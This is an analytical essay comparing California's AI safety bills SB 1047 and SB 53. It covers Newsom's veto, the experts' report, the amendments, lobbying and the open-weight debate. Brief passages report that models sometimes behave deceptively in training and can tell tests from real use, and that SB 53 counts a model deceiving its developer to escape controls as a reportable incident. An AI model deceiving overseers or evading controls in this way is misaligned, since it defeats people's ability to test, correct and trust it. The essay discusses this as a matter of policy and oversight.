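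This reading also removes the apparent contradiction with Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce, since a "surgical" law can apply to companies of every size if it addresses one narrow practice. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and, as thezvi observed, makes no exception for open models. Newsom was evidently willing to put a light duty on small developers. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought Newsom meant some of what he wrote.

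Whether or not Newsom's objection was sincere, regulating uses would not deal well with the harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. It works when the user is known and law-abiding. For example, the state can tell a utility how to test software before connecting it to the grid. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not register that use or follow rules for it. thezvi argued that only the developer can prevent such misuse. He and Ball also expected rules on uses to burden ordinary businesses far more than SB 1047 would have, since every company that deployed AI would need to comply.

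One can also read Newsom as asking for evidence before legislation. His conduct supports this reading more than it supports any other ground in the veto message. He had separated demonstrable from hypothetical risks at Dreamforce, he signed bills that he said addressed "specific, known risks", and he commissioned the missing analysis on the day of the veto. When the experts' report came out in June 2025, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the group's task in the same words.

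Newsom wanted evidence but never said how much would be enough. Without such a standard, a governor can put off any bill about a danger that has not yet materialised. His demand for evidence is also in tension with his statement that California could not afford to wait for a catastrophe. SB 1047's testing and record-keeping duties would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

### How the stated grounds fare against SB 53

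Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, so we can check each of these grounds against a bill he accepted. The compute threshold cannot fully explain the veto, because both bills share it. In one respect SB 53 relies on size even more openly than SB 1047 did. Its official subject line in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) is "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

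SB 53 also places no duties on smaller models, and its requirements don't depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting such as a hospital. If Newsom had objected in principle to regulating models by size, or to ignoring where people use them, he would have had much the same reason to veto SB 53.

The "false sense of security" objection is even harder to defend. SB 53 places lighter duties on much the same group of large models, so it should protect the public less. Newsom could reply that a disclosure law misleads nobody because it is presented as offering less protection than a safety law. That is fair, but it changes his objection from one about the models SB 1047 left out to one about how much protection the bill was presented as offering.

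The comparison is consistent with Newsom's complaint about stringency. He had objected to "stringent standards" for basic functions, and a legislature can meet that objection by relaxing the standards without changing the threshold. On this view, he could accept using size to decide who must publish a safety framework, but not who must hire auditors and answer in court for unreasonable risks. His Dreamforce remarks about a chilling effect fit this view, since that effect depends on how heavy the duties are.

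Newsom's demand for evidence also still stands, although it is hard to say what changed his mind. By September 2025 he had his experts' report. Its three leaders said in a statement released by the Office of the Governor of California (2025) that SB 53 moved the state towards the report's principles of transparency and "trust but verify". Those are policy principles, not findings about how dangerous the models had become. The report may have persuaded Newsom, or it may have given him respectable cover for signing a law he already accepted once its duties were lighter. Li's support would have been especially useful as cover because she had opposed SB 1047.

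Predictions from September 2024 help somewhat in judging who read Newsom correctly. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, took the veto message literally and warned that Newsom wanted a bill covering all AI models, and that opponents of SB 1047 would regret rejecting a narrow one. thezvi did not believe that Newsom wanted a more comprehensive bill, but he too feared that rules on uses would come next. The frontier law that Newsom signed imposed narrower duties than SB 1047 and still selected models by computing power. Piper's claim that Newsom would also have vetoed a more comprehensive bill remains untested, because the Legislature never sent him one.

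## How SB 53 was written, narrowed and signed

Wiener built SB 53 largely on the work of the experts Newsom had appointed on the day of the veto. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes released a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and published the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers principles for lawmakers without endorsing or opposing any bill. Three weeks after it was published, Wiener turned many of those principles into duties in SB 53.

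### What the experts recommended

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, so the group had to decide what counts as evidence about a harm that has not happened yet. It argued that observed harm is only one kind of evidence. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. Lawmakers can also use modelling, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier industries.

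The group also considered a dilemma described in an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but a government that waits for better evidence may be unprepared if AI capabilities suddenly improve. Bommasani and colleagues favoured rules that produce evidence, such as duties to disclose risks and report incidents. Such rules are useful even to people who doubt the danger, because they would help show whether those doubts are justified.

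The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that developers know the most about their own models, so the state should draw on their expertise and require them to publish what they know. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check what developers publish. The group pointed to tobacco, where suppressing independent research limited consumers' choices and led to expensive litigation, and to energy companies that had documented the risks of climate change internally. It said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

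The approach combined public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and incident reporting after release. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the group argued that existing whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may not be protected. The group also recommended mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users.

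The experts were more cautious about thresholds than Wiener was in either of his bills. They considered thresholds imperfect but necessary, and thought training compute works best as an easy first filter for companies that may deserve closer scrutiny. They wanted lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. They also advised against general thresholds based on company size, though SB 53 ended up with a revenue test. They said a size threshold could miss a small company with a powerful model, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and could catch a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

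### What had changed since the veto

Bommasani and colleagues reported that models had improved rapidly in the nine months since the veto. Much of the progress came from "inference scaling", which means using more computing power when a model answers a question, not only during training. The compute needed to build a model of a given ability had also fallen. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users, had become markedly better, although evidence on their practical usefulness was still uneven.

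Inference scaling weakens the case for a threshold based on training compute, because a model can become more capable by using more computing power when it runs, without exceeding the threshold. SB 53 does not count this computing power.

The evidence of danger also grew between the March draft and the final report. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. The group also cited signs that models sometimes behave deceptively during training and can often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could underestimate the danger.

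Most of these findings came from the developers themselves, who have reasons both to advertise a model's power and to play down its risks. The report also cited a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, although it cautioned elsewhere that exam-style tests can be a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. Newsom had asked about the trajectory of AI, and the group mostly reported that experts disagreed on whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with partial evidence for each view. Newsom therefore got a stronger case for acting under uncertainty, but not a definitive forecast.

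### From January to July 2025

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. The version that passed the Senate protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. It met no recorded opposition. Two Senate policy committees approved it 13–0, the Appropriations Committee 6–0, and the full Senate 37–0 on 28 May, according to the Senate floor analysis. Because the bill did not yet contain the main duties it later placed on frontier developers, the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for regulating them.

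Wiener added those duties in the Assembly on 8 July. The new text required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol, issue a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. It did not require specific tests or safeguards.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 16 July and strengthened it. Wiener agreed to require annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. The amended bill also required developers to disclose the capability levels at which they would take action, and to tell the state when a model first reached one. The committee made one concession to smaller companies, a revenue threshold of $100 million, which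 Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal that month.

The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the experts' doubts about compute. But the experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size, so the test followed only part of their advice.

### What the September amendments removed

On 5 September Wiener narrowed the bill again. The committee listed the changes in its 11 September analysis and wrote that their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The table shows how the main provisions changed.

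| Subject | Text of 8 July | After the July hearing | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All above 10^26 operations | Also needed revenue over $100 million | All above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Casualties that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
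| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Power to redefine coverage | Attorney general, by regulation | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature only |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
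| Highest penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

Some of the changes tidied the text. The July version defined "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" separately, and the final version merges the two definitions. The final version also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, risks from lawful federal activity, and losses in share value.

Other changes reduced the information the bill was meant to produce. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights to the state within 15 days, but the enacted law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, by which time the warning is much less useful. The experts had valued incident reporting in other industries partly because it reveals near misses. The enacted law still covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to escape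 controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrably increases catastrophic risk.

Losing the audits also weakened the "verify" half of the experts' slogan. The auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge that. The second check would have mattered because vague promises are easier to keep.

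One part of the bill, the penalties for minor violations, became harsher. Under the July text, a company that unknowingly missed a deadline without endangering anyone risked a fine of up to $10,000, and had 30 days to correct a first violation of this kind. The September text dropped the grace period and replaced the tiered penalties with fines that depended on the severity of the violation, up to a single maximum of $1 million.

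Some descriptions of SB 53 are misleading because they predate these revisions. Summaries that mention audits starting in 2030, a $100 million revenue threshold or $10 million penalties describe the July version. Even the Senate floor analysis of the September text reprints statements from Wiener's office and the bill's sponsors that developers report incidents to the attorney general, who can change the bill's coverage, although the amendments had already changed both points.

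### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places additional duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

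Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put these details in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

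A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework, and then comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company

- decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them;
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
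- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The framework must also cover the use of recognised standards, internal governance, and when the company will update it. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

SB 53 turns a company's voluntary safety promises into legal duties, but the company still writes them. The law sets no minimum level of safety. A company can weaken its commitments if it publicly explains the change, but it may not publish a strict framework and then ignore it.

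In their transparency reports, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework. A company may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

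Companies may use some of the most capable models internally long before releasing them. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The office must keep these summaries confidential.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. From 2027 the office must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary. It may also accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's.

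The whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to those who use it. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

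Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish reports and disclose incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Unless a company commits many violations, bad publicity or the risk of a later lawsuit may well deter it more than the fine.

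### The two texts side by side

The table compares the final text of each bill.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute, plus some costly fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations, including later training by the developer |
| Size of company | No test | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
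| Harms in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from some causes, with a catch-all for comparable harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind |
| Before training | Security measures, ability to shut down, written protocol | No separate duties |
| Safety plan | Redacted protocol, with a duty of reasonable care | Published framework, with a duty to comply with it |
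| Release | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Shutdown | Must cover all copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Internal use | Assessment and safeguards before most uses | Large developers send confidential summaries of any assessment |
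| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical-harm risks | Employees working on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cluster operators | Must check and record large customers | No duty |
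| Changes to coverage | State agency could change compute thresholds from 2027 | Department of Technology advises the Legislature every year |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; only for harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |
| Other remedies for the state | Injunctions and damages | None in the penalty clause |
| CalCompute | Plan due by January 2026, if funded | Plan due by January 2027, if funded |

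SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 in almost every provision, but it allows the state to fine a large developer for refusing to publish a safety plan, even if nobody was in danger. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could probably have sought only a court order in that case.

The bills differ most in who judges whether a risk is acceptable. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a developer had taken too little care or released a model that was too dangerous. SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's promises and punish it for misleading the public, but a company that openly describes weak safeguards has complied. The California Legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings, writing that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". SB 53 also leaves existing legal duties in place, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence.

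### Who supported and opposed the bill

Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on the September list of SB 53's supporters from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a letter the committee quoted, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It also feared that without a legal requirement, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

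Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it already published a safety policy and system cards, and the law would make its rivals do the same. But its position was consistent with the approach it had urged on Wiener in 2024. SB 53 follows that approach, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, except that it leaves out shared liability for catastrophes.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, but none of them appears on the committee's list of supporters or opponents of SB 53. Nor do the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The opponents who argued in public were therefore mostly business groups. The companies and investors missing from the list weren't necessarily neutral, since a company can write to the governor privately or leave its objections to a trade association.

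The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. In July, Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that the paperwork would burden startups. According to the committee's July analysis, the group also objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 1047 had that threshold but SB 53 did not, so at least part of the group's letter seems to have been aimed at the previous year's bill.

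The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. Their letters are better evidence of what industry wanted, because they contain specific requests that one can compare with the September text.

They got much of what they wanted. In July they objected that developers had to describe their safety practices "in specific detail", which they compared to a bank putting a plan of its security cameras online. They also objected to the attorney general's power to redefine coverage and to counting contractors as employees. Wiener removed all three provisions. They wanted exclusions for publicly available information, federal operations and cases where the model had not materially contributed to the harm, and the law includes them. They had also asked that only intentional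 or reckless falsehoods count as violations, but received a narrower exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Yet in September the trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener made further changes. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation, clearer limits on responsibility for models that others had modified, and protection from a $1 million fine for a "paperwork error". Their most basic complaint was that the bill still singled out developers by size instead of models by risk. They quoted Newsom, who had said much the same about SB 1047. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million took the bill further from what they said they wanted, since it moved more developers of powerful models into the lighter tier. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, as the new text was less than a week old.

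Supporters outside the industry accepted the cuts. The three sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and their coalition included labour unions, children's advocates, AI safety groups and the University of California. Whether the cuts won over the people who mattered most depended as much on lobbying and liability as on the bill's text.

### The final votes and the signature

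The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the amended text 29–8 the next day. The Senate floor analysis gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, probably an early count, since it notes that the roll call was not yet available. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously in May, so the eight noes show that the added duties, even in their reduced form, lost it some support. The Assembly margin was much wider than the 48–16 vote for SB 1047. Both houses passed SB 53 with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but overrides are so rare that this probably put little pressure on Newsom.

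Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. In his office's announcement, he said that California had shown it could protect communities through regulation while its AI industry continued to thrive, and that SB 53 struck this balance. He had expressed a related worry at Dreamforce a year earlier, that the wrong law would lose the state its lead.

The act's findings address Newsom's other demand, for evidence. They endorse the principles of the experts he had appointed and say the experts' report reflects advances in capability that could pose catastrophic risk. In July, the draft findings said there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless developers took reasonable precautions, but the version Newsom signed says more cautiously that "there is concern".

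## The objection that rules would burden innovation and startups

When Newsom signed SB 53, he said California could regulate AI while its industry continued to thrive. A year earlier, investors, business groups and founders had told him that SB 1047 would drive that industry away. They mostly spoke on behalf of startups, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that groups representing the industry's biggest firms opposed the bill from its introduction in February 2024, a few months before startups became vocal.

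### The case against the bill

Opponents' most familiar argument was that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups pay outside counsel and spend most of their money on computing. It also argued that audits would be difficult for both auditors and companies because there were no standard measures of AI safety. The firm concluded that the bill would help big technology companies by burdening their smaller rivals.

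The bill could also hurt startups that never train their own models. Engine (2024), a group that lobbies for startups, argued that competition between model developers gives startups better and cheaper models to build on, and that the bill would discourage companies from developing models. Andreessen Horowitz added that a startup could suddenly lose the model behind its product if the state shut that model down, though the final text would have required a court order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI, and feared that the bill would deter them from building on open models.

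Investors also worried about uncertainty. The National Venture Capital Association explained in a letter (NVCA, 2024) that venture funds usually last ten to fifteen years and back companies that lose money for much of that time. It said inconsistent rules, compliance costs and liability would send investment to other technology centres. The fear of open-ended risk had some basis, because SB 1047 capped civil penalties but not the damages a court could award.

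Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, predicted in a comment on the founders' *Open Letter* of September 2024 that a duty of reasonable care would freeze safety practices, because copying everyone else is the safest defence in court. The final bill would have reduced this problem by letting courts consider whether a developer's protocol was better than its competitors'. But a developer would still have found it harder to defend an unusual method that failed than a conventional one.

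Some opponents warned that companies would leave California. OpenAI said businesses might flee the state (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Andreessen Horowitz noted that California ranked only ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs. In a letter quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), a coalition warned that even a marginal shift of startups to other states could hurt the budget, because California relies heavily on taxing capital gains.

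There were many of these warnings, but not all were independent. NVCA's letter shares a sentence almost word for word with *Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper that the California Chamber of Commerce published in February 2025. Both say the bill would "only hamstring businesses" from developing technology that could protect against dangerous models built elsewhere. The *Open Letter* had 228 signatures by mid-September, but at least four people appear twice, and the signatories include partners at Andreessen Horowitz and employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Counting letters therefore exaggerates how many people had studied the bill for themselves, though shared wording doesn't make an argument insincere or wrong.

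### Whether the thresholds would have caught ordinary firms

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". He said he had added the $100 million cost test partly to protect startups and was still waiting for detailed proposals from either Y Combinator or a16z.

Andreessen Horowitz answered that early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. It compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which, if unchanged, would now apply to a smartphone.

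The firm's evidence did not fully support its conclusion. It cited startups that had raised over $100 million from investors, but the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train a particular model. The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to further training. The threshold for new models was 10^26 operations, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached it.

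The cost test also makes it less likely that cheaper computing would bring ordinary firms under SB 1047. The bill's two thresholds for a new model, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so a developer can pass the compute threshold and still be exempt. Engine feared that regulators would lower the compute threshold over time, but the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech noted that they could not change the cost threshold.

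The firm's argument is more persuasive for startups that raise very large sums. The $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation, so more companies would have crossed it if training budgets grew faster. World Labs, the startup run by Fei-Fei Li, had raised $230 million, Brice reports, and could in principle have paid to train a covered model. The bill had no test of a company's age, staff or revenue, so Wiener was wrong to say that it exempted startups as such. But few startups can spend $100 million on one model, and it's hard to see why a model should be exempt from safety rules because its developer is new.

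### Three companies under the two laws

Hypothetical companies show more precisely whom each text would have reached.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $5 million on further training of another developer's covered model | No developer duties | Probably no duties |
| Spends $12 million on such training and uses 3 × 10^25 operations | All developer duties | Probably no duties |
| Has $40 million in revenue and trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations | All developer duties if the computing costs over $100 million; otherwise none | Basic transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower rules; no safety framework and no civil penalty |

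The company that spends $5 million is the most typical startup of the three, and SB 1047 would have exempted it because its spending falls below the $10 million minimum. The original developer would probably have remained responsible for the modified model instead. The bill would have barred that developer from shifting its liability to the startup by contract, so the developer might have restricted who could modify its model.

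SB 1047 would have been much harder on the company that spends $12 million. By passing both limits, the company would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If compliance cost $1 million a year, an invented figure, it would add about 8% to the company's computing bill, compared with at most 1% for a developer that had spent $100 million. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $1.2 million if a court counted only the further training, but over $11 million if it also counted the original training, and the bill didn't specify which to count.

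In the $12 million case, SB 1047 would also have regulated a company that spent $12 million but not one that spent $80 million. Spending $12 million buys 3 × 10^25 operations only if computing costs 40 cents or less per 10^18. At that price, a company training a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations pays at most $80 million, and the bill would not have covered it. One defence is that the cheaper project starts from a model that already cost over $100 million and may produce the more dangerous model. But the example supports the complaint that the thresholds were a poor guide to a company's ability to bear the cost of complying.

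The company with $40 million in revenue is the kind of startup Andreessen Horowitz had in mind, because it would need investors to pay for training. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on the company if computing cost more than 50 cents per 10^18 operations, and none otherwise. SB 53 imposes only the basic duties on it, whatever the price of computing.

SB 53 is less clear about the two companies that modify someone else's model. The copy of the law published by AGORA includes "the original training run" when counting a model's computing power, which might seem to add the first developer's computing power to the startup's. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that only the startup's own training counts. On that reading, neither company comes close to 10^26 operations. Even on the stricter reading, they would have only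 the basic duties unless their revenue, combined with that of companies that control them or share their owner, exceeded $500 million.

### Whether companies could escape by leaving

Wiener said the claim that startups would leave California was false, because SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in the state. A company that moved away would still have to comply unless it also gave up its California customers. He compared the bill to California's data privacy law, which works the same way.

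Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text never said this. It was right about the definition of "developer", which covers anyone who trains a covered model and does not mention California. The firm argued that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, so developers could avoid the bill by moving. Wiener's account was more consistent with how he wanted the law to work, but the question would probably have ended up in court. A clause on doing business in California could easily have reduced the doubt.

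The clearest example of a planned departure came from Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the AI company Nous Research, who wrote in the *Open Letter* that his company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California in response to the bill. This is better evidence than a general warning, but it is his own account, and he gave it while asking for a veto. He also did not say whether Nous trained models large enough for the bill to cover. The state loses jobs even if a company moves because it misunderstands a law or dislikes the state's politics. But if the cause is a misunderstanding, explaining the bill more clearly might prevent the move as well as amending it would.

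### Evidence on cost and relocation

NVCA, Engine, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Andreessen Horowitz all warned of harm to startups or investment, but none estimated what compliance would cost a company. CalChamber wrote that the bill could cost the state tens of millions of dollars, which it linked to lost tax revenue, but did not explain how it reached that figure. Wiener argued that the extra cost would be small because the large developers had already promised to test their models. That is a fair point about those companies, but a startup developing its first frontier model would not have had a testing programme in place.

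Andreessen Horowitz's statistics on jobs and new businesses don't show how a safety law would affect AI startups either, because they describe the whole technology sector. Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2023, over $27 billion, according to Bloomberg Law. So investors were still putting their AI money in California despite its reputation for heavy regulation. Wiener similarly noted that San Francisco had recovered after people declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. Neither point shows what a safety law would do, since California might have attracted even more investment with lighter rules.

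Investment totals and counts of companies leaving California cannot isolate the effect of SB 53. Comparing California with other states may not isolate it either, because the law's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on location. If SB 53 reaches companies elsewhere that sell to Californians, the comparison group is under the same law. Comparing developers just above and below $500 million in revenue is also difficult, because very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations and they differ in many other ways. One large funding round could outweigh any effect of the law. Researchers could better measure the compliance burden by asking developers how many hours they spend on their frameworks and reports, and how much of that work they did before the law required it.

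### How far the objection explains the two decisions

Newsom said publicly that he worried about regulation hurting the industry. In May 2024 he warned of the danger "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase a shiny object", in remarks quoted by CalChamber. He repeated this worry at Dreamforce and, more briefly, in his veto message. But he did not mention startups in the message, and his main complaint, that the bill left smaller models alone, was nearly the opposite of what the founders wanted. His stated reasons therefore included concern for California's lead, but not for startups.

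The startup argument influenced the bills' contents, including SB 1047's $100 million cost test, but the objectors did not drop their opposition. Engine called the threshold changes an improvement but still opposed the bill, and in part of its August letter it criticized a pre-training safety determination that the Assembly privacy committee had removed in June. NVCA and the founders asked for a veto after the last amendments. CalChamber later wrote that "no amount of fixing or fine tuning" would have been enough, because it objected to regulating models at all. For these groups, the burden on startups was at most one reason for opposing the bill.

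Wiener went further to accommodate smaller companies in SB 53, and according to the bill's findings, the law should avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. But raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million mostly helped companies with revenue between those two figures, which are fairly large businesses, rather than startups. A small company at the frontier ended up with more obligations under the final text than under the July version, which had exempted smaller developers.

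Concern for startups does not easily explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 1047 already exempted nearly all startups, and SB 53 covers some that SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted. Their duties under SB 53 are much lighter, which may have reassured him about the few that train frontier models. But SB 53 also has looser rules for the largest developers, without SB 1047's compulsory audits or its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. If Newsom was concerned about California's lead in AI, those changes probably mattered more to him, because that lead depended mostly on companies too large for any startup exemption.

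## The objection that rules would deter open release of models

Most startups build on models that someone else trained, and many of those models are open-weight. Some of SB 1047's best-known opponents therefore worried more about whether large developers would keep publishing their models than about what the bill would require of small companies.

### Why the same duty weighs more on open release

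A developer that learns its model is helping people design a pathogen can block those requests, close the accounts behind them, retrain the model or switch it off, provided it hosts the model on its own servers. If it has published the weights, it can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

Removing a published model's safeguards also takes little effort. According to Brookings, a committed person could remove them from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, shows how little training can change a model. OpenAI says its models start to behave differently after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). GPT-4's original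 training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures that may be unreliable.

A law that makes developers responsible for modified copies requires more of those who publish weights. A developer that hosts its model can decide who may fine-tune it and can monitor the results. An open-weight developer has to do its safety work before release, for example by testing copies with the safeguards removed or by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. If that isn't enough, its only option is to keep the weights private. A duty to be able to shut down every copy would rule out open release.

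But open release also has safety benefits. The committee pointed out that independent experts can't examine the inner workings of a closed model, so a rule that discouraged open release could reduce outside scrutiny as well as risk.

### Li's article and the other defenders of open models

The best-known version of this objection to the bill is Li's (2024) *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*. She argued that programmers who fear that someone will delete the model they build on will be slower to write code for it or to collaborate. She thought universities would suffer most because they have far less data and computing power than large companies and rely on open models for teaching and research. She also objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse of a model, when no developer can predict every use.

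The article, which Fortune published on 6 August 2024, had influence in Congress. Later that month, eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that they sided with Li. Ion Stoica, who directs a computing laboratory at Berkeley, shared Li's concerns, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

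Fortune introduced Li as a computer scientist and did not mention her startup, World Labs. Lovely complained in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the congressional statements didn't mention it either, although Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. The complaint is fair, because readers would have wanted to know that Li ran an AI company and shared a backer with the campaign against the bill. Fortune (2024) did mention the company in its report on the veto, nearly eight weeks later. But the omission doesn't make Li's argument wrong, and a Stanford professor would be expected to worry about universities even if she didn't have a company.

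Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in July that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was not one of them. After the veto, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) that open source "came closer to taking a major blow than many people realize". He thought the bill made the basic mistake of regulating a technology instead of its applications. He thanked several people for helping to defeat it, including Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whom he called a powerful advocate for open research and open source.

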